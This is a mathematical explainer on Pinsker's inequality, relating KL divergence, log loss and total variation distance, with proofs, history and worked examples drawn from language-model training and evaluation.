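# Pinsker's inequality: what log loss says about telling a model from its data

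## Log loss, KL divergence and total variation

Pinsker's inequality is a theorem of information theory that bounds the total variation distance between two probability distributions in terms of their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Total variation distance measures how well any test could tell samples of one distribution from samples of the other. KL divergence measures how much worse one distribution predicts data that come from the other. Standard training of a generative model, such as a language model, lowers a KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality is the usual reason to expect the model's samples to be hard to tell from real data.

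Throughout, P is the distribution the data come from, and Q is the model. Both assign a probability to every outcome x, such as a word, an image or a whole document. Logarithms are natural. Sums run over a finite or countable set of outcomes; for continuous data, they become integrals.

To illustrate all the definitions, suppose a sentence begins "She ordered a cup of" and only three words can follow. Writers continue with "tea" 60% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "cocoa" 10%, so P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The model assigns Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is correct for coffee, too low for tea and too high for cocoa.

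### Log loss and entropy

When x occurs, a model that gave it probability Q(x) incurs a loss of −log Q(x). The loss is zero if the model was certain of x, and it grows without limit as Q(x) approaches zero. Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of this quantity over outcomes from the data distribution:

log loss = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

In the example, the model's log loss is 0.693 on tea, 1.204 on coffee and 1.609 on cocoa. The average, weighted by how often writers use each word, is 0.938.

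A code designed for Q uses about −log Q(x) units of length to encode x, so log loss is also the average length of the data after compression with the model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats predictor and compressor as the same thing and proposes that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which is the exponential of log loss. The example's perplexity is about 2.55, which means the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to an even choice among about two and a half candidates.

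Even a perfect model has a positive log loss here, because the writers themselves vary. Setting Q equal to P gives the entropy of the data:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

For the three words it is 0.898. No change to the model can alter it, since Q does not appear in the formula.

The difference between the two numbers is the KL divergence. To see where it comes from, split the loss on a single outcome in two:

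−log Q(x) = −log P(x) + log(P(x)/Q(x))

The average of the left side under P is the log loss. On the right, the first term averages to the entropy and the second to

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

So log loss = entropy + KL(P‖Q), and in the example 0.938 = 0.898 + 0.040. KL divergence is the part of the loss that a better model could remove.

This identity connects training to KL divergence. Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the model that gives the training examples the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest average −log Q(x). With enough examples, that average approximates the log loss. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so the model with the lowest log loss also has the lowest KL divergence from the data.

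### Properties of KL divergence

KL divergence is never negative. The proof takes one line, using the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. Summing over the outcomes that P can produce,

−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) ≤ 0

with equality only when P and Q are the same. It follows that entropy is the lowest log loss any model can reach. Single terms of the sum can still be negative. Tea contributes 0.109 to the example's divergence and cocoa contributes −0.069, because the model is better prepared for cocoa than it needs to be.

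KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a true distance, as Canonne (2022) notes in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*. Here, exchanging them gives KL(Q‖P) = 0.047 instead of 0.040, but the difference can be enormous in other cases. Training uses KL(P‖Q), which averages over the data. It heavily penalizes a model that gives little probability to something writers do produce, but only lightly penalizes one that produces things no writer would. Suppose a model matches the data perfectly, except that it emits gibberish one time in a hundred. It gives every real outcome 99% of the correct probability, so KL(P‖Q) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because gibberish has zero probability under P.

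The last property is that KL divergence has no upper limit. If the model in the example gave cocoa no probability at all, with Q = (0.7, 0.3, 0), its log loss and KL divergence would both be infinite, because one cup in ten is cocoa and the log loss on each of those cups would be infinite. Such zeros are common in practice. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, compare language models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They note that the KL divergence between two otherwise similar systems becomes infinite if one samples from only the 20 most likely tokens and the other from the 30 most likely, or if one censors swear words.

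Entropy, log loss and KL divergence are in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. Dividing nats by log 2, about 0.693, converts them to bits, so the example's 0.040 nats are 0.058 bits. Total variation has no unit, so any inequality between it and KL divergence contains a constant that depends on the base of the logarithm, and putting bits into a formula meant for nats gives a wrong answer.

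### Total variation in four forms

An event is any set of outcomes, such as "the word is tea" or "the document contains a spelling mistake". The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P,Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Three words make eight possible events, and the two probabilities of an event differ by at most 0.1. The difference is exactly 0.1 for "tea" (0.6 against 0.5) and for "tea or coffee" (0.9 against 0.8), so TV = 0.1.

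Nobody could check every event for a large set of outcomes, but there is no need to. The best event consists of exactly those outcomes to which P gives more probability than Q. Adding any other outcome can only shrink the gap or leave it alone, and so can removing one of these. The gap is then P's total surplus over Q. Since both distributions sum to 1, P's surplus on these outcomes equals its shortfall on the rest, and adding up all the absolute differences counts the same amount twice. So

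TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The surplus is also whatever remains of P after removing the part it shares with Q, which gives a third form:

TV(P,Q) = 1 − Σ min(P(x), Q(x))

| Word | P | Q | Absolute difference | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| cocoa | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Half of 0.2 and 1 − 0.9 both equal 0.1. The third form shows that total variation is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Unlike KL divergence, total variation is symmetric. The model that never predicts cocoa is at total variation of only 0.1 from the data, even though the KL divergence is infinite.

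Some authors leave out the half and use the plain sum, which runs from 0 to 2. This changes every constant. For instance, a bound on the square of total variation changes by a factor of four. It helps to check which convention a paper follows before using an inequality from it.

The fourth form is less obvious. It is the smallest probability that two words, X and Y, differ when a single procedure produces both, with X taken alone following P and Y taken alone following Q. The procedure may link the two words in any way. If it draws them independently, they differ 59% of the time. A better procedure makes the words match as often as possible. With probability 0.9, it draws one word, choosing tea, coffee or cocoa in the proportions 5 : 3 : 1, and uses it for both X and Y. Otherwise, it sets X to tea and Y to cocoa. X then follows P, Y follows Q, and the two differ with probability 0.1.

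No procedure for drawing X from P and Y from Q can make them differ with probability less than the total variation (TV). For any event A, P(A) − Q(A) is at most the probability that X falls in A and Y does not, and X and Y differ whenever that happens. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove that the smallest possible probability of disagreement always equals the TV. So if the randomness in the data source and the model is suitably linked, replacing the source with the model changes the outcome only a fraction TV of the time.

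### Tests and scores

Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws one sample from P or from Q according to the result, and asks a tester which it was. The tester has some set A of outcomes on which to answer "P", and answers "Q" on all others. The probability of a right answer is

½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

The largest value of the last bracket over all choices of A is the total variation, so the best possible test is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. The test computes the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) and answers "P" whenever the ratio is above 1. In the example, the tester answers "P" on tea and "Q" on cocoa, can give either answer on coffee, and is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

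Computer scientists describe the same situation with a distinguisher, a function that takes a sample and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its average output on samples of P and on samples of Q, and the largest advantage of any distinguisher is again the total variation. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a distinguisher for language models that outputs 1 when a text breaks some rule that the training texts always obey. Its advantage, ignoring the sign, is the rate at which the model breaks the rule. If 3% of a model's programs contain a syntax error that never occurs in the data, total variation is at least 0.03.

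The best possible tester knows P and Q exactly and has unlimited time to compute with them. A small total variation therefore limits how well any reader, classifier or statistical test can tell P from Q. Even when the total variation is large, the difference may be harmless if exploiting it takes more skill or computing time than any real tester has.

Many quantities of interest, such as the share of readers who like a text or the fraction of tests that a program passes, are scores rather than yes-or-no answers. Let f(x) be any score between 0 and 1. Its averages under P and Q differ by Σ f(x)(P(x) − Q(x)). This sum is largest when f is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 elsewhere, and then it equals the total variation. So the averages differ by at most the total variation. Price and colleagues give this as a reason to measure total variation when a company changes the software that runs a language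 model, since a bound on it limits the change in any evaluation result. The score does need a fixed range, because if a rare outcome can count for a million points, the averages can differ hugely even when the total variation is tiny.

At a total variation of 0.01, the best test is right 50.5% of the time, and a score that averages 80% on real data would average between 79% and 81% on the model's samples. At a total variation of 0.5, the best test is right 75% of the time, and the two averages could differ by as much as 50 percentage points.

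Even a total variation of 0.01 can matter for rare events. Total variation limits the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio, so something that happens once in ten thousand samples of the data could happen about once in a hundred samples of the model. Someone worried about a rare but disastrous kind of output would need a much smaller total variation.

All these figures also apply to a single sample. In the three-word example, if a tester receives two independent samples from the same source, the total variation is 0.17 and the tester is right 58.5% of the time. Polyanskiy and Wu show that for any two fixed distributions that differ, the total variation between collections of n samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

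### What training can measure

Log loss is easy to estimate. A developer takes texts that the model did not see in training, computes −log Q(x) for each and averages the results. This requires samples from P, but not the probability P(x) of any of them.

Total variation is harder to estimate. One formula for it, which Price and colleagues use to compare two language models, is the average over samples x from P of 1 − Q(x)/P(x), with negative values counted as zero. In the example, tea contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.5/0.6) = 0.1 and the other words contribute nothing. The formula works well when both distributions are models, because their probabilities can be computed. But nobody knows the probability that human writers would produce a given page. Estimating total variation from samples alone is infeasible in general. Price and colleagues cite results showing that even testing whether two distributions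 over strings of n bits are equal can take on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. For strings of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of plain text, that is about 10^15 samples.

So developers track log loss. Kaplan (2026) published the curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026, shortly after OpenAI released its own. OpenAI's curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out collection of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity, another name for log loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

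The entropy of a fixed collection of data is constant, so when log loss falls, KL divergence falls by the same amount. Because the entropy is unknown, though, we can't tell from log loss how much divergence remains. A user would like to know how often a careful programmer could tell the model's code from the company's own, or how much the rate of bugs might differ between them. These are questions about total variation, and a log loss curve can help answer them only if a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation.

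## What Pinsker's inequality says and why it holds

A small KL divergence does guarantee a small total variation. For any two distributions P and Q,

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

This is Pinsker's inequality. In the three-word example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.0401, so the total variation is at most 0.142 and the best tester is right at most 57.1% of the time. The actual values are 0.1 and 55%.

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives an equivalent form, which is easier to prove:

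KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P,Q)²

In this form, the inequality sets a minimum log loss for any model that can be distinguished from the data. For example, a model at total variation 0.1 from the data must have a log loss at least 0.02 nats above the data's entropy.

For the unhalved sum V = Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, the inequality is V ≤ √(2 KL), or KL ≥ V²/2. Sason and Verdú (2015) use this version in *f-Divergence Inequalities*. If KL divergence is measured in bits, the constant 2 in KL ≥ 2 TV² becomes 2/ln 2, or about 2.885. With base-10 logarithms, the example's divergence is 0.0174, and putting that number into the formula for nats would wrongly give an upper bound of 0.093 on the total variation.

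Because total variation is symmetric, the inequality also holds with KL(Q‖P) on the right, and the smaller of the two divergences gives the better bound. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, add the two versions to get KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) ≥ 4 TV². The choice helps most when one divergence is infinite. The model that never predicts cocoa, with Q = (0.7, 0.3, 0), has an infinite KL(P‖Q), but its KL(Q‖P) is 0.108, so its total variation is at most 0.232. However, a log loss measurement does not provide KL(Q‖P), because KL(Q‖P) depends on the unknown probabilities P(x) of the model's own samples.

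Like developers, mathematicians often use the inequality because they want to know about total variation but find KL divergence easier to work with. *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszar's f-divergences. Part I* gives the example of Andrew Barron's stronger version of the central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many independent random quantities approach a bell curve. Barron proved that the KL divergence from the bell curve goes to zero, and Pinsker's inequality then implied that the total variation does too.

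### A proof with coins

The shortest proof establishes the inequality for two coins first, then reduces every other pair of distributions to that case. Canonne, who takes the proof from lecture notes by Yihong Wu, calls it "nearly magical".

Suppose P is a coin that lands heads with probability p, and Q is one that lands heads with probability q. The gap between the two is |p − q| for heads and the same for tails, so TV = |p − q|. The KL divergence is

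KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

To compare this with (p − q)², imagine a forecaster who gives heads the probability x when the true probability is p. The forecaster's log loss is −p log x − (1 − p) log(1 − x). It is lowest at x = p, and its slope at any other x is (x − p)/(x(1 − x)). The KL divergence is the extra loss from forecasting q instead of p, so it equals the total of these slopes along the way:

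KL = ∫ (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) dx, from x = q to x = p

The product x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, its value at x = 1/2. Take q below p. Putting 1/4 in place of x(1 − x) can then only make the integral smaller, so

KL ≥ 4 ∫ (p − x) dx = 2(p − q)²

If q is above p, swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" puts it below. If q is 0 or 1 and p is different, either the KL divergence is infinite and the inequality holds trivially, or the same calculation applies. This proves the inequality for coins.

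The square comes from the numerator, p − x. Log loss is flat at its minimum, so when a forecast is slightly wrong, a little more error adds almost no loss. The slope grows in proportion to the error, so the accumulated loss grows with the square of the error.

Now let P and Q be distributions over words, images or whole documents. Pick any event A, and suppose that someone looks at a sample and reports only whether A occurred. The report is a coin with heads probability P(A) if the sample comes from P, and Q(A) if it comes from Q. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to samples of P and Q cannot increase their KL divergence. So

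KL(P‖Q) ≥ KL of the two coins ≥ 2(P(A) − Q(A))²

This is true of every event. For the event with the largest gap, the right side is 2 TV², which completes the proof.

For yes-or-no reports, the data processing inequality follows from an exact identity. Let B be the event that A does not occur. Write P_A for the distribution of a sample from P given that it falls in A, and define Q_A, P_B and Q_B in the same way. Then

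KL(P‖Q) = KL of the two coins + P(A) KL(P_A‖Q_A) + P(B) KL(P_B‖Q_B)

For an outcome x in A, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) equals P(A)/Q(A) times P_A(x)/Q_A(x). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and averaging over P gives the identity. KL divergence is never negative, so neither are the last two terms, and dropping them cannot increase the total.

### What the proof throws away

The proof loses some KL divergence when it reduces the sample to a coin flip, and more when it replaces x(1 − x) with its maximum, 1/4. In the three-word example, two events tie for the largest gap, 0.1, and the proof works with either.

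| Event | Probability under P and Q | KL of the two coins | Lost by reducing to a coin | Lost by using 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| tea or coffee | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.0367 | 0.0034 | 0.0167 |

Both rows start at 0.0401 and end at about 0.02, which is 2 TV², but the drop occurs at different points.

Reducing P and Q to coins discards any differences between them within the event and within its complement. The event "tea" lumps coffee together with cocoa, and half of the KL divergence comes from the model's mistake about how often writers choose cocoa over coffee. *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) points out that the total variation is unaffected, because the coins for the best event are as far apart as P and Q are. The reduction preserves the KL divergence only if the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) is constant on A and constant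 outside it. A model whose errors vary in size from one outcome to the next has a larger KL divergence than the minimum possible for its total variation.

Replacing x(1 − x) by 1/4 barely weakens the bound when the event happens about half the time, but weakens it greatly when the event is rare. Suppose a mistake occurs in two documents per thousand under P and in one per thousand under Q. The KL divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions is 0.00039, almost 200 times the 0.000002 that the inequality guarantees.

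### A second proof, from improving the model

Another proof starts by asking how much a developer could lower the model's log loss by using a test that tells its samples from real data. Let f be any function that gives each outcome a score. Multiply each probability Q(x) by e^f(x), and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

R(x) = Q(x) e^f(x) / E_Q[e^f]

Here E_Q denotes an average over samples of Q, and E_P an average over samples of P. The new model R favors outcomes with high scores. On data from P, its log loss is lower than Q's by

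Σ P(x) log(R(x)/Q(x)) = E_P[f] − log E_Q[e^f]

If the scores are badly chosen, this number is negative and the model has become worse. It can never exceed KL(P‖Q), since KL(P‖Q) is all the log loss that Q has above the entropy. So for every f,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f] − log E_Q[e^f]

The two sides are equal when f is log(P(x)/Q(x)), because R is then P. KL(P‖Q) is therefore the largest value that the right side can take over all scores f, which is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. (If the best score is infinite somewhere, finite scores come as close as one likes.) Canonne calls the formula "Thomas' Favourite Lemma", after the computer scientist Thomas Steinke.

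To get Pinsker's inequality, take the event A on which P exceeds Q by the most. Choose a positive number λ, and let the score be λ on A and −λ everywhere else. The average score is then higher under P than under Q by 2λ(P(A) − Q(A)), which is 2λ TV. The remaining piece is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound in probability theory. For scores between −λ and λ, it gives

log E_Q[e^f] ≤ E_Q[f] + λ²/2

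The lemma holds because the score f stays between −λ and λ, so its variance is at most λ² under any distribution. The function log E_Q[e^(tf)] is zero at t = 0, where its slope is E_Q[f], and its second derivative is the variance of f under a reweighted version of Q. Integrating the bound λ² twice from t = 0 to t = 1 shows that log E_Q[e^f] is at most E_Q[f] + λ²/2.

Putting the pieces together, KL ≥ 2λ TV − λ²/2. Dividing by 2λ and rearranging,

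TV ≤ KL/(2λ) + λ/4

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the λ that gives the smallest bound. When KL is 0.02, for example, λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.4 both limit the total variation to 0.125, while λ = 0.2 limits it to 0.1. The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, at λ = √(2 KL). Each term is then √(KL/8), and their sum is √(KL/2).

The square root comes from a trade-off in how far to shift the model toward the outcomes that a test associates with real data. A shift of size λ reduces log loss by an amount proportional to λ times the test's advantage, minus a penalty of at most λ²/2. The best shift is proportional to the advantage, and so is the reduction per unit of shift, so the net reduction is proportional to the advantage squared. With λ = 2 TV, the net reduction is at least 2 TV².

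The argument works for any distinguisher, not just the best one. Anyone who has a distinguisher with an advantage of 0.1 can in principle use it to lower the model's log loss by at least 0.02 nats, though rescaling the probabilities over all possible documents may take too much computation. It follows that if a model's log loss is within 0.02 nats of the entropy, no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.1.

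Both proofs have the same weakness, which is that they assume the largest possible variance. One bounds x(1 − x), the variance of a coin that scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, by its maximum of 1/4. The other uses Hoeffding's lemma, which assumes the largest variance that the range of scores allows. Koolen derives the best possible bound on total variation in terms of KL divergence, also by minimizing a sum of two terms. One term is KL/(2λ), and the other is a curve that lies below λ/4 and touches it at λ = 0. Pinsker's inequality replaces that curve with its tangent, the line λ/4. When the KL divergence is small, the optimal λ is also small, and there the line and the curve almost coincide. They separate at larger divergences, and once KL exceeds 2, Pinsker's bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous.

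### Why the constant cannot be improved

Could the 1/2 under the square root be smaller? Canonne rules this out with a fair coin P and a coin Q that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε. The total variation is ε, and the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = ½ log(1/(1 − 4ε²))

For small ε this is very close to 2ε², so KL/TV² approaches 2 as the bias shrinks.

| TV = ε | KL | KL/TV² | Pinsker's limit on TV |
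|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5108 | 3.19 | 0.505 |
| 0.25 | 0.1438 | 2.30 | 0.268 |
| 0.1 | 0.0204 | 2.04 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.00020004 | 2.0004 | 0.010001 |

If TV ≤ √(c KL) held for all pairs with some c below 1/2, then KL/TV² would be at least 1/c, which is more than 2. A coin with a small enough bias would violate this bound.

The same coins show that no constant C makes TV ≤ C × KL true for all pairs. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the KL divergence is about 0.000002, so the bound would be 0.0002, but the total variation is 0.001. Any other C fails once ε is well below 1/(2C). A bound that replaces KL with any power of it above 1/2 fails for the same reason.

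So a developer who knows only a model's KL divergence has to rely on the square-root bound. Lowering the guaranteed limit on total variation from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundredfold reduction in KL divergence, from 0.02 to 0.0002. A particular model's total variation can be well below the limit. The model from the previous section that emits gibberish one time in a hundred has a KL divergence of about 0.01 and a total variation of 0.01, while Pinsker's inequality only limits the total variation to 0.07.

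### History

The inequality is named after the Soviet mathematician Mark Pinsker because of a book he published in Russian in 1960, which appeared in English in 1964. Sources disagree about what the book proves. Reid and Williamson, in an appendix on the history of such bounds, credit Pinsker with the modern inequality, including its constant. *Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* (2013) credits him with the weaker KL ≥ TV². According to Sason and Verdú, the book contains no inequality of this form, though two of its bounds together imply KL ≥ TV²/102.

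Rioul (2024), in the history lecture *L'héritage de Marco Schützenberger en statistiques et théorie de l'information*, agrees with Sason and Verdú. He reports that Pinsker's two bounds combine to give TV ≤ KL + 10√KL, and he traces KL ≥ TV² to an unpublished 1964 book by Sakaguchi. Their account is more convincing because it identifies what Pinsker did prove. The constant 1/102 gives an upper bound on total variation about 14 times as high as the modern one.

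According to Rioul, Imre Csiszár stated the sharp constant without proof in 1966 and proved it in 1967. Solomon Kullback also published a proof in 1967, and Johannes Kemperman followed in 1968. Canonne says the three found the constant independently. Some authors therefore call the result the Pinsker–Csiszár–Kullback inequality.

All three came after Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a French doctor and mathematician better known for his work on formal languages. Rioul found that Schützenberger's doctoral thesis of 1953 already contained a stronger inequality for coins:

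KL ≥ 2 TV² + (4/9) TV⁴

Both constants are the best possible, and the data processing inequality extends the result to all distributions. Kullback built on Schützenberger's work in 1967 but printed 4/3 instead of 4/9. Igor Vajda pointed out the error, and Kullback acknowledged it in 1970. Two coins with p = 0.3 and q = 0.6 show the error, because their KL divergence is 0.1838, which is above the correct lower bound of 0.1836 but below the misprinted one of 0.1908. Reid and Williamson attribute the corrected inequality to Kullback's 1967 paper and write the extra term as V⁴/36, which equals (4/9) TV⁴.

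Later authors improved the bound in several ways. Flemming Topsøe added a further term, (32/135) TV⁶, in 2001. Vajda had already found a bound in 1970 that remains informative however large the divergence is. Erik Ordentlich and Marcelo Weinberger took another route in 2005 by letting the constant depend on Q. For two coins, as *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains, they replaced the 2 in KL ≥ 2(p − q)² with

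log((1 − q)/q) / (1 − 2q)

This approaches 2 as q approaches 1/2 and is larger for every other q. At q = 0.01 it is about 4.7, so it recovers some of what the coin proof loses on rare events.

Beiglböck and Zona (2025), in *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation*, adapt the inequality to sequences that unfold over time. Ordinary total variation is the smallest probability that linked draws from P and Q differ, where the link may use the whole of both sequences at once. They allow only links in which neither sequence depends on the other's future, which can make the distance larger. For sequences of n steps, they prove a bound √n times as large as Pinsker's and show that the factor cannot be smaller. If the restriction applies to only one of the two sequences, a factor of 2 is enough for any length.

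## How close the bound is when the divergence is small

For every small value of the KL divergence, some pair of distributions has a total variation very close to Pinsker's limit, √(KL/2). In this worst-case sense, Canonne is right to call the inequality tight in general when the KL divergence is vanishingly small, and so is Koolen, who plotted it against the best possible bound and observes that it becomes tight near zero. But the inequality is not tight for every pair. A model can come arbitrarily close to the data while Pinsker's limit stays well above the actual total variation.

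To see this in the three-word example, suppose a developer shrinks all of the model's errors in proportion, first to a tenth and then to a hundredth of their original size.

| Model's probabilities for tea, coffee, cocoa | KL | Pinsker's limit on TV | TV | Limit divided by TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.0401 | 0.142 | 0.1 | 1.42 |
| 0.59, 0.3, 0.11 | 0.000553 | 0.0166 | 0.01 | 1.66 |
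| 0.599, 0.3, 0.101 | 0.0000058 | 0.00170 | 0.001 | 1.70 |

The KL divergence falls by a factor of almost 7,000, and the bound becomes slightly looser relative to the quantity it bounds. If the developer keeps shrinking the errors, the last column approaches 1.71.

### The shape of the errors

To see where such a number comes from, measure the model's error on each outcome in relative terms:

r(x) = P(x)/Q(x) − 1

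When r is 0.2, x is 20% more common in the data than in samples from the model. In the original example, r is 0.2 for tea, 0 for coffee and −0.5 for cocoa. As long as Q gives some probability to everything in the data, r averages to zero over samples from the model, because P and Q both sum to 1.

Total variation is exactly half the average size of r:

TV = ½ E_Q|r|

KL divergence is the average of (1 + r) log(1 + r) under Q. For small r, this function is close to r + r²/2. The first term averages to zero, which leaves

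KL ≈ ½ E_Q[r²]

*On f-Divergences* (2018) proves that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as the largest relative error tends to zero. KL(Q‖P) has the same limit, so the order of the two distributions doesn't matter in the limit. The proof also shows that the approximation is off by at most about 11% if no relative error exceeds 10%.

Putting this into Pinsker's inequality turns the limit √(KL/2) into ½√(E_Q[r²]), so

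Pinsker's limit / TV ≈ √(E_Q[r²]) / E_Q|r|

This is the root-mean-square error divided by the mean error. Making every error smaller by the same factor changes the top and the bottom equally, so the ratio has no reason to approach 1 as the model improves. It depends on how unevenly the model's errors are spread. The mean square of |r| equals its squared mean plus its variance, which gives

KL ≈ 2 TV² + ½ Var_Q(|r|)

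The 2 TV² is Pinsker's minimum, and the rest comes from errors of uneven size.

The bound is nearly exact only if that variance is very small compared with TV², which means |r| is almost the same everywhere. Since r averages to zero, it must then be positive on half of the model's probability, where the model is too low, and negative on the other half, where the model is too high by the same percentage. Even if r is exactly +c on one half and −c on the other, KL is slightly larger than 2 TV², because KL is c²/2 + c⁴/12 plus smaller terms and 2 TV² is c²/2. The two are exactly equal only when P = Q.

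The bound is loose when a model is wrong about only a few things. Suppose r is +c or −c on a fraction m of the model's probability and zero on the rest. Then the ratio of Pinsker's limit to the total variation is 1/√m. If the errors affect 1% of what the model produces, the limit is ten times the total variation, however small c is.

### Three pairs of distributions

The following pairs all have a small KL divergence.

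| Data and model | KL | Pinsker's limit on TV | TV | Limit divided by TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with heads probability 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.0204 | 0.101 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| Bell curves with means 0.1 and 0, variance 1 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.0399 | 1.25 |
| Coins with heads probability 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.0031 | 0.039 | 0.01 | 3.9 |

The pair with the smallest divergence has the loosest bound.

For the nearly fair coins, r is −0.17 on heads and 0.25 on tails, so the two errors are similar in size. If the model is the fair coin and the data come from the biased one, |r| is exactly 0.2 for both heads and tails, and the limit is even closer, at 0.1003. Coins of this kind are used to prove that the constant in Pinsker's inequality is optimal.

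For the bell curves, the KL divergence is exactly half the squared distance between the means. If that distance is a small δ, the model's relative error r at a sampled number x is close to δx. The error is almost zero in the middle of the curve, where most samples fall, and grows toward the tails. For a standard bell curve, the root mean square of x is 1 and the average of |x| is √(2/π), so the ratio of the first to the second is √(π/2), about 1.25. Pinsker's limit therefore stays about 25% too high as δ shrinks, but it is still a useful estimate.

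The last pair could describe a mistake that occurs in 1% of real documents and 2% of the model's. The model overstates the mistake by a factor of two, but its error on everything else is only 1%. For any two coins that are close together, the ratio is about

1 / (2√(q(1 − q)))

where q is the model's probability of heads. This is 1 for a fair coin and 3.6 at q = 0.02. (The table has 3.9 because an error of −0.5 is too large for the approximation to be accurate.) At one in ten thousand it is 50. No finite factor covers all pairs, even among those with a tiny divergence.

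### Using the model's own probabilities

A developer knows Q but not r, because r depends on P. For some models Q, Pinsker's inequality can never be close to equality, because no event has probability 1/2 under Q. Ordentlich and Weinberger's constant depends on Q for this reason, and *A distribution dependent refinement of Pinsker's inequality* identifies the best constant for each Q.

*Fano's inequality for random variables* contains a short proof that also shows where the formula for coins, log((1 − q)/q)/(1 − 2q), comes from. For a fixed q, the ratio KL/(p − q)² is a convex function of p. Its minimum is at p = 1 − q, where the data's probability of heads equals the model's probability of tails. The KL divergence there is (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q), and dividing it by (p − q)² = (1 − 2q)² gives the formula.

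Write φ(q) for this constant. By the data processing inequality, every event A then satisfies

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL/φ(Q(A)))

A bound on total variation has to hold for the least favorable event, the one whose probability under Q is closest to one half. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L_1 balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2018) describes this with a balance coefficient β, the smallest probability of at least ½ that Q gives to any event, and calls Q balanced if β = ½. The general inequality is KL ≥ φ(β) TV². This β is close to 1 for unbalanced distributions, whereas the balance coefficient in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) is small for them.

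How much the refinement helps depends on what counts as one outcome. If a language model is 95% sure of the next word, β is 0.95 and the constant is 3.27, which lowers the limit on total variation by 22%. For whole documents, the gain nearly vanishes. Berend and colleagues point out that β is at most ½ + q_max/2, where q_max is the probability of the most likely outcome. If we add outcomes to a set one by one until its probability passes one half, the last outcome adds at most q_max, so the total either just before or just after it is added lies within q_max/2 of one half. If no document has a probability above one in a thousand, the constant is less than 2.000001.

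Berend and colleagues also ask what the lowest possible KL divergence is for a given Q when the data are at total variation at least t from it. For an unbalanced Q and t below 2β − 1, the answer is exactly the divergence between two coins with probabilities β − t and β. For small t this is about

t² / (2β(1 − β))

In the example of the 1% and 2% mistakes, β is 0.98 and the multiplier of t² is about 25.5, compared with 4.05 from Ordentlich and Weinberger's formula and 2 from Pinsker's. Their multiplier is much smaller than 25.5 because their formula must also hold for data that contain the mistake 98% of the time. At a KL divergence of 0.0031, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to 0.039, Ordentlich and Weinberger's formula limits it to 0.028, and the exact bound limits it to 0.012. The actual total variation is 0.01.

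For a balanced Q, the lowest possible divergence is 2t² plus a term of order t⁴, so Pinsker's inequality is nearly the best bound possible from Q and the divergence alone. The data distribution that reaches this minimum, up to terms of order t⁴, is Q multiplied by 1 + 2t on an event of probability one half and by 1 − 2t elsewhere. This is the even pattern of errors described above, but the data need not follow it. The three-word model is balanced, because it gives "tea" a probability of exactly one half, and Pinsker's limit is still 42% too high for it.

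### Outputs that never occur in the data

Knowing something about P can help far more than knowing Q. Suppose A is a set of outputs that never appear in the data, such as programs that don't compile when every program in the data does. How often can the model produce outputs in A?

Apply the data processing inequality to the report of whether A occurred. Under P this is a coin that never lands heads, and under Q it lands heads with probability Q(A). The divergence between the two coins is −log(1 − Q(A)), so KL ≥ −log(1 − Q(A)), or

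Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL)

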